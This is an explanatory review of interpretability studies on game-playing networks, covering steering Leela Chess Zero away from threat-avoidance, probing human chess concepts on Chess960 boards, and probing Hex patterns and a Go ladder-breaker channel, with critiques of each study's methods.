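For each concept and layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which small change in the activations would most increase the final layer's preference for the concept. They averaged these changes over 10,000 positions from computer games and all 64 squares, which gave a single direction v. They then changed the activations h of every square to

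h′ = h + α · n · v

The direction v has length 1, n is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α steers Leela away from the concept. The team chose α on half of the 10,000 general puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

The best result came from changing the activations after layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. Changing the activations along fifty random directions had much smaller effects on average. Over all 10,000 puzzles, Leela with the best setting solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved before, about 1.5% of its earlier successes.

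The team then applied the same setting to the filtered set of forgotten puzzles. After they removed 53 puzzles that also appeared in the general set, the setting recovered 71.7% of the rest. They hadn't used these puzzles to choose the concept, layer or strength, so the figure isn't inflated by picking the best of many attempts.

When steered at layer 2 to favour attacks on the opponent's king, Leela solved 92.1% of the general puzzles, but it failed 186 that it had previously solved. For the forgotten puzzles that it recovered, about three quarters of the gain in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the final layer. Steering at layer 2 therefore weakened the final layer's tendency to reject the correct move more than it helped the earlier layers find it.

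### Does steering remove a safety preference or just favour forcing moves?

In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the first move of the solution is a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Any change that made Leela play more of these moves would solve some of the puzzles, even if it had nothing to do with safety. The best setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, and those solutions can't have come from restoring an earlier top choice. It recovered a much higher share of the forgotten puzzles, 62.4%, as we would expect if steering counteracts an override, but forgotten puzzles may also be closer decisions that are easier to change.

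Sandmann and colleagues tested this alternative by measuring how well each concept distinguished captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves from the other candidate moves. Concepts that distinguished them more clearly also tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles at layer 13. They then fitted this relation on 27 other concepts and used it to predict the effect of the four safety concepts. The two kinds of threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king did better than predicted, by 1.7 to 3.2 times the typical deviation. The kind of move therefore explains part of the effect, but apparently not all of it.

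The player's own king safety did only slightly better than predicted. Steering against it helped only in the last layers and reached 90.9% at best. So the evidence that a preference for safety overrides the solution comes mainly from threats and the opponent's king, and much less from the safety of the player's own king, which is what "safety" most naturally suggests.

Steering may also change concepts other than threats. The direction v changes Leela's choice of moves, and many concepts change together when a different move becomes likely. A sacrifice, for example, alters material, mobility and threats at once. Steering with several other concepts also did better than steering with random directions. The experiment therefore doesn't identify a separate representation of threats in layer 13, and Sandmann and colleagues state that they don't know how the network implements the preference.

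The tests for look-ahead detected the moves of a particular winning line, whereas the steering used Stockfish's threats term, which counts immediate attacks and those one move away. To show that Leela computes Stockfish's threats without acting on them, a researcher would have to train a probe for that term and compare its readings with the layer's preference on the same boards.

### Ordinary positions and game phases

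Sandmann and colleagues measured the late shift towards safety on 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, so it doesn't depend on the unusual nature of the puzzles. But they tested steering only on puzzles, where there is always a winning move and it is often forcing. In an ordinary position, a sacrifice is usually a mistake, so making Leela less cautious could do far more harm there than the 129 lost puzzles suggest. Measuring that harm would require playing complete games with the steering switched on.

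We lack even the first of these comparisons for look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues list their focus on unusually complex positions as a limitation, and the later studies also test for future moves using puzzles. A fair comparison would use ordinary positions that match the puzzles in material and have one clearly best line with no sacrifice. The probe would then have a definite answer to predict, and its accuracy could show whether Leela represents future moves even when its choice of move hardly depends on them.

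None of the three studies splits its results by game phase. Sandmann and colleagues calculate preferences with Stockfish's middlegame, endgame and phase-weighted values, but they use the same mixture of positions for all three, as the AlphaZero study does. Grouping the 10,000 positions by the pieces left, and using the middlegame values for every group, would show whether the late layers still favour king safety after the queens have gone.

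## Do the findings hold for unfamiliar chess positions and for other games?

Nearly all the chess positions in these studies come from games that began from the standard starting position, so a probe, or the network itself, could be relying on arrangements that are common in such games. One study tested this with chess games that start from shuffled positions. Studies of Hex and Go also use boards where a pattern stays the same while its importance changes.

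### Concepts in Chess960

In Chess960, the pieces move as usual, but those behind the pawns start in one of 960 orders, so memorised openings are of little use. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human concepts in a network playing both standard chess and Chess960.

The network, from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), is a transformer with 270 million parameters that learned to predict Stockfish 16's evaluations of moves in 10 million human games. It takes a position written as text, followed by one candidate move, and forecasts the result after that move. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and takes the one with the best forecast.

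For standard chess, Lomasov and colleagues used positions from the Strategic Test Suite, which Schut and colleagues used with AlphaZero. For Chess960, they collected 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each of six concepts, and had players rated above 2200 label them. One concept is the knight outpost, a square deep in the opponent's position where a pawn protects the knight.

They tried three kinds of probe. The first adapts the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues, choosing v to minimise

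λ Σ |vᵢ| + average of max(0, v · r⁻ − v · r⁺)

As before, r⁺ comes from a position with the concept and r⁻ from one without it. The second term penalises pairs in the wrong order. The second probe is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The first two probes use only the activations at the token for the network's chosen move. The third is a small neural network that uses all 79 tokens.

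The table gives the accuracy of the first two probes in per cent. "Transfer" means training on standard chess and testing on Chess960.

| Concept | Vector: standard | Vector: transfer | Vector: Chess960 only | Logistic: standard | Logistic: transfer | Logistic: Chess960 only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 | 77.0 | 72.5 | 72.2 |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 | 77.2 | 70.4 | 62.9 |
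| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 65.9 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 58.9 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 70.4 |

The paper's headline accuracy of up to 85% in early layers comes from the concept vectors. If this is the share of pairs ordered correctly, as in the method the paper adapts, it isn't comparable with the share of single positions that a probe classifies correctly. When the readings for positions with and without the concept follow bell curves of equal width, a direction that orders 85% of pairs correctly classifies only about 77% of single positions correctly. Logistic regression achieves close to that, so the information the two probes detect may be equally clear.

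### Did the network or the probe fail on shuffled positions?

Lomasov and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on Chess960 as 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the loss in their own results is smaller, averaging 7.6 percentage points across the three probes and six concepts. The eighteen drops range from 1.5 to 11.7 points, and only four exceed 10.

On Chess960 positions, logistic probes trained on standard chess beat those trained on Chess960 for all six concepts, probably because the Chess960 probes had too little training data. The team held back a fifth of the data for testing, which left each Chess960 probe about 32 positions with the concept from which to fit 1,024 weights. The directions learned from standard chess evidently still carry information on Chess960 positions, which is also evidence against the idea that the network recognises concepts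 only in familiar arrangements.

The remaining loss has at least three possible causes. The network may represent the concepts less clearly on unfamiliar boards. The probe may rely on features that often accompany a concept in standard games, such as a castled king or a knight on its usual route to the outpost, and shuffling makes these less reliable. The Chess960 positions may also be harder or labelled to a different standard, since different people chose them.

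A sample of 240 is too small to distinguish these. If an accuracy of 72% is based on 40 positions with the concept and 40 without it, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. The general decline is more believable than any single drop because all eighteen changes are declines, although the three probes share the same positions, so their results aren't independent. We can't say that accuracy falls more for knight outposts than for centre control.

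Researchers could label many thousands of Chess960 positions without more work from experts, because a program can find open files and knight outposts by rule. They could then train new probes on those positions. If the new probes were as accurate as probes on standard chess, the problem would have been the old probes, not the network. Otherwise, researchers could train probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. The paper reports neither score, and they would show whether the concepts are simply harder to detect in Chess960 positions.

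### Why do the scores fall in deeper layers?

Lomasov and colleagues probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network, which they say has 18 layers, though Ruoss and colleagues give 16. Accuracy was typically 70–85% in the two early layers and 50–65% at layer 15. For pawn play in the centre, the accuracy of the standard-chess concept vector on Chess960 positions fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a drift from human concepts towards "alien" representations that play better.

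The first two probes may do worse in later layers because they read the token for the chosen move. In the first layers, this token mainly identifies the move, but by the end it has to hold a forecast of the result. In the Strategic Test Suite, a position belongs to the theme "advancing the a, b or c pawns" because such an advance is the right move. A probe could therefore detect the theme by recognising the move, and fail once the network no longer needs to track which move it is evaluating. Information about the board may still be present at other tokens. The third probe could have found it there, but it scored only 57–67% even on standard chess, so its decline in later layers is weak evidence that the information has gone.

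For the same reason, the labels indicate only the concept that matters most, not every concept on the board. A position in the pawn-advance group may well have an open file too. To test whether the probes respond to the board or to the candidate move, researchers could run the network on the same position with a different move. If a probe for knight outposts still detected the outpost while the network was evaluating a king move, it would be responding to the board, and otherwise probably to the move.

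### Playing on boards that never occur in training

Lomasov and colleagues take the network's weaker play in Chess960 as a sign of memorisation. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) measured Chess960 play in detail in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a similar transformer of the same size to predict Stockfish's best move directly, after removing from the training data positions that can only arise through promotion, such as those with three white queens. The program did not restrict the transformer to legal moves.

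In Chess960 games, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal. On puzzles of the kind removed from training, it chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, compared with 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. Its only illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles were with pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield the king, and it made these in 4 of the 342 puzzles with a pin.

Strategy carried over less well. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. On Lichess, however, its rating was about the same in both, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also lose the benefit of their memorised openings in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as before. On artificial boards with up to fifteen white knights, 90% of the network's moves were legal, but only 2% matched Stockfish's first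 choice. These results measure play, so they don't show which concepts the network represented, but they make it unlikely that all its knowledge is tied to familiar arrangements.

### Hex: the same pattern with different stakes

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Pieces stay where they are placed. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering and colleagues studied an AlphaZero-style network that plays Hex on a nine-by-nine board.

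Their nine concepts are patterns that human players learn. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces of one colour are separated by two empty cells that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces are connected. Other patterns connect pieces over longer distances or to the edge. Two of the nine describe cells where it is pointless to play, including dead cells, whose colour can't affect the result.

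The team generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some without. They also made two versions of each pattern. In the short-term version, the pattern is connected to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, it isn't connected to them, so it is useful but not decisive. None of the chess probes compared boards where the concept was the same but its importance differed.

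Probes detected both the long-term and short-term versions of the patterns, with slightly lower scores for the long-term ones, so the network encodes a bridge even when it doesn't decide the game. Long-term patterns were easiest to detect in the middle of the eight layers and short-term patterns in the last ones. Networks with two and four layers showed the same tendency. Lovering and colleagues conjecture that short-term patterns appear later either because recognising them requires information from the whole board, which takes more layers, or because they bear directly on the next move and so stay close to the output.

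The team made boards without the pattern by moving the pattern's pieces to random cells, which in the short-term version would usually also break the winning connection. A probe in the last layers could then score well by reading the network's forecast of who will win, without detecting the bridge. Comparing bridges with other winning patterns would remove this clue. The study also doesn't report training a probe on one version and testing it on the other, so we don't know whether the network encodes a bridge along the same direction in both.

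### Using a pattern only when it is needed

The team tested whether the network used the patterns that help a player connect separately from whether it represented them. For each concept, they built 100 boards on which the opponent was about to win and then played into the pattern, so the network's side would lose unless it gave the correct reply. By the end of training, the network passed these tests for all seven such patterns.

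The test positions gave the opponent an immediate threat because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward quick wins. In one example, Black already had a guaranteed win, but the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. AlphaZero also passed fewer tests when the opponent posed no immediate threat. A researcher who saw only those games could have concluded that the network hadn't learned the pattern, when it had found another way to win.

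The tests for dead cells measured whether the program avoided them during the rest of the game. It filled them in about a quarter of the tests, and the concept was also harder to detect with probes than most. A wasted move doesn't change the result when the game is already won, so training does little to make the network recognise dead cells in those positions. This is some evidence for selective encoding, though comparing dead cells in close games and decided ones would test it more directly.

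The evidence that the network uses the patterns it represents also has gaps. All the forced tests require stopping an opponent who is about to win, so the network might pass some of them with a general rule for blocking. The team didn't check whether the network and the probes failed on the same boards, or whether changing the representation of a pattern changed the network's move.

### Go: a stone that matters only if there is a ladder

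An experiment on Leela Zero did change the representation. Leela Zero is an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and shares no weights with Leela Chess Zero. In Go, a group of stones is captured once it has no empty points next to it. In a ladder, the attacker keeps reducing the group to one such point, and the defender keeps adding a stone to escape. The stones zigzag across the board until they reach the edge, where the group is captured. A defending stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, lets the group escape. One distant stone can therefore decide whether the attacker should start the ladder, but it matters in this way only when there is a ladder.

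Ladders are difficult for Go programs. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the input to the program KataGo marks stones that a ladder can capture. Leela Zero's input contains only the recent positions of the stones and whose turn it is, so any knowledge it has of ladders must come from training.

Researchers built 50 pairs of boards, identical except for a breaker, and measured the log probability that the policy head gave to continuing the ladder. It averaged −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, which correspond to probabilities of about 40% and 3%. They then copied some of the activations from the board with the breaker into the run without it, and calculated

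effect = (patched − without breaker) / (with breaker − without breaker)

where each term is a log probability. Zero means that the copied activations made no difference, and 100% means that they accounted for all of it.

The network has 40 blocks, each with 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Copying channel 118 alone in the first five blocks changed only 1,805 of roughly 3.7 million activations, but it had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower a probability of 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel only two points per block in any direction, so channel 118 responds to the breaker about as early as the design allows.

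Moving one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder changed the policy completely but left channel 118 looking almost the same. Leela Zero therefore represents the distant stone even when there is no ladder for it to break, and other parts of the network determine whether that affects the move. This was a comparison of activations by eye, so it doesn't show how consistently the channel behaves across real games. The channel may also represent something more general than a ladder breaker, such as a defending stone further along a diagonal.

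The mechanism involves more of the network than channel 118 alone. The researchers found 154 combinations of block and channel that help form the signal, but these reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect. After the first five blocks, the information spreads widely. Channel 118 also handles ladders in only one of the four diagonal directions, and similar channels seem to handle the other three. Leela Zero was worse at judging ladders that had already run for longer, perhaps because players seldom play them out, which would mean its knowledge depends partly on familiarity.

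### Patterns on the board and patterns worth mentioning

Another Go study compares what is on the board with what a human thought worth mentioning. For *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022), Tomlin, He and Klein collected 9,524 games with comments by human reviewers. They trained linear probes on two Go networks to predict whether the board contained patterns such as ladders, walls and eyes (empty points enclosed by one player's stones), and whether the comment used particular Go terms.

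Probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the terms best in later ones. They ranked a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one 96–98% of the time for patterns, but only 68–70% for terms. Reviewers often don't mention obvious eyes, so their comments partly depend on what they consider relevant, and later layers may contain more of the information behind that judgement. But Tomlin and colleagues warn that comments also mention things that never happened in the game, and they attribute much of the gap in scores to such noise. A fairer test would use only boards with an eye and predict whether the reviewer mentioned it.

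### Comparing the three games

The Hex and Go results both suggest that a network can encode a pattern in positions where the pattern doesn't determine the move. They are better evidence for this than the Chess960 results because the researchers changed how much the pattern mattered while keeping most of it in place. In Leela Zero, the early blocks detect a possible ladder breaker, and the rest of the network responds to whether there is a ladder.

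The layer numbers don't support a common rule about depth, because "early" means something different in each network. The Hex network connects every cell to every other in its first layer, Leela Zero passes information between neighbouring points, and the chess transformer was probed mainly at one token. The reported peaks also depend on the labels, which describe a pattern in Hex and the theme of the best move in the Chess960 study.

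In Hex, a few pieces define a bridge or a possible breaker, so a network can detect either on every board with little computation. King safety in chess combines attackers, pawn cover and possible checks, so a network might compute these ingredients in every position but combine them only when an attack is possible. To apply the Hex design to chess, researchers could keep the pieces around a king fixed and change the other side of the board, so that the attack decides the game in one version and an unrelated forced win decides it in the other. If the network computes king safety regardless of its importance, a probe for it should give the same reading in both versions.
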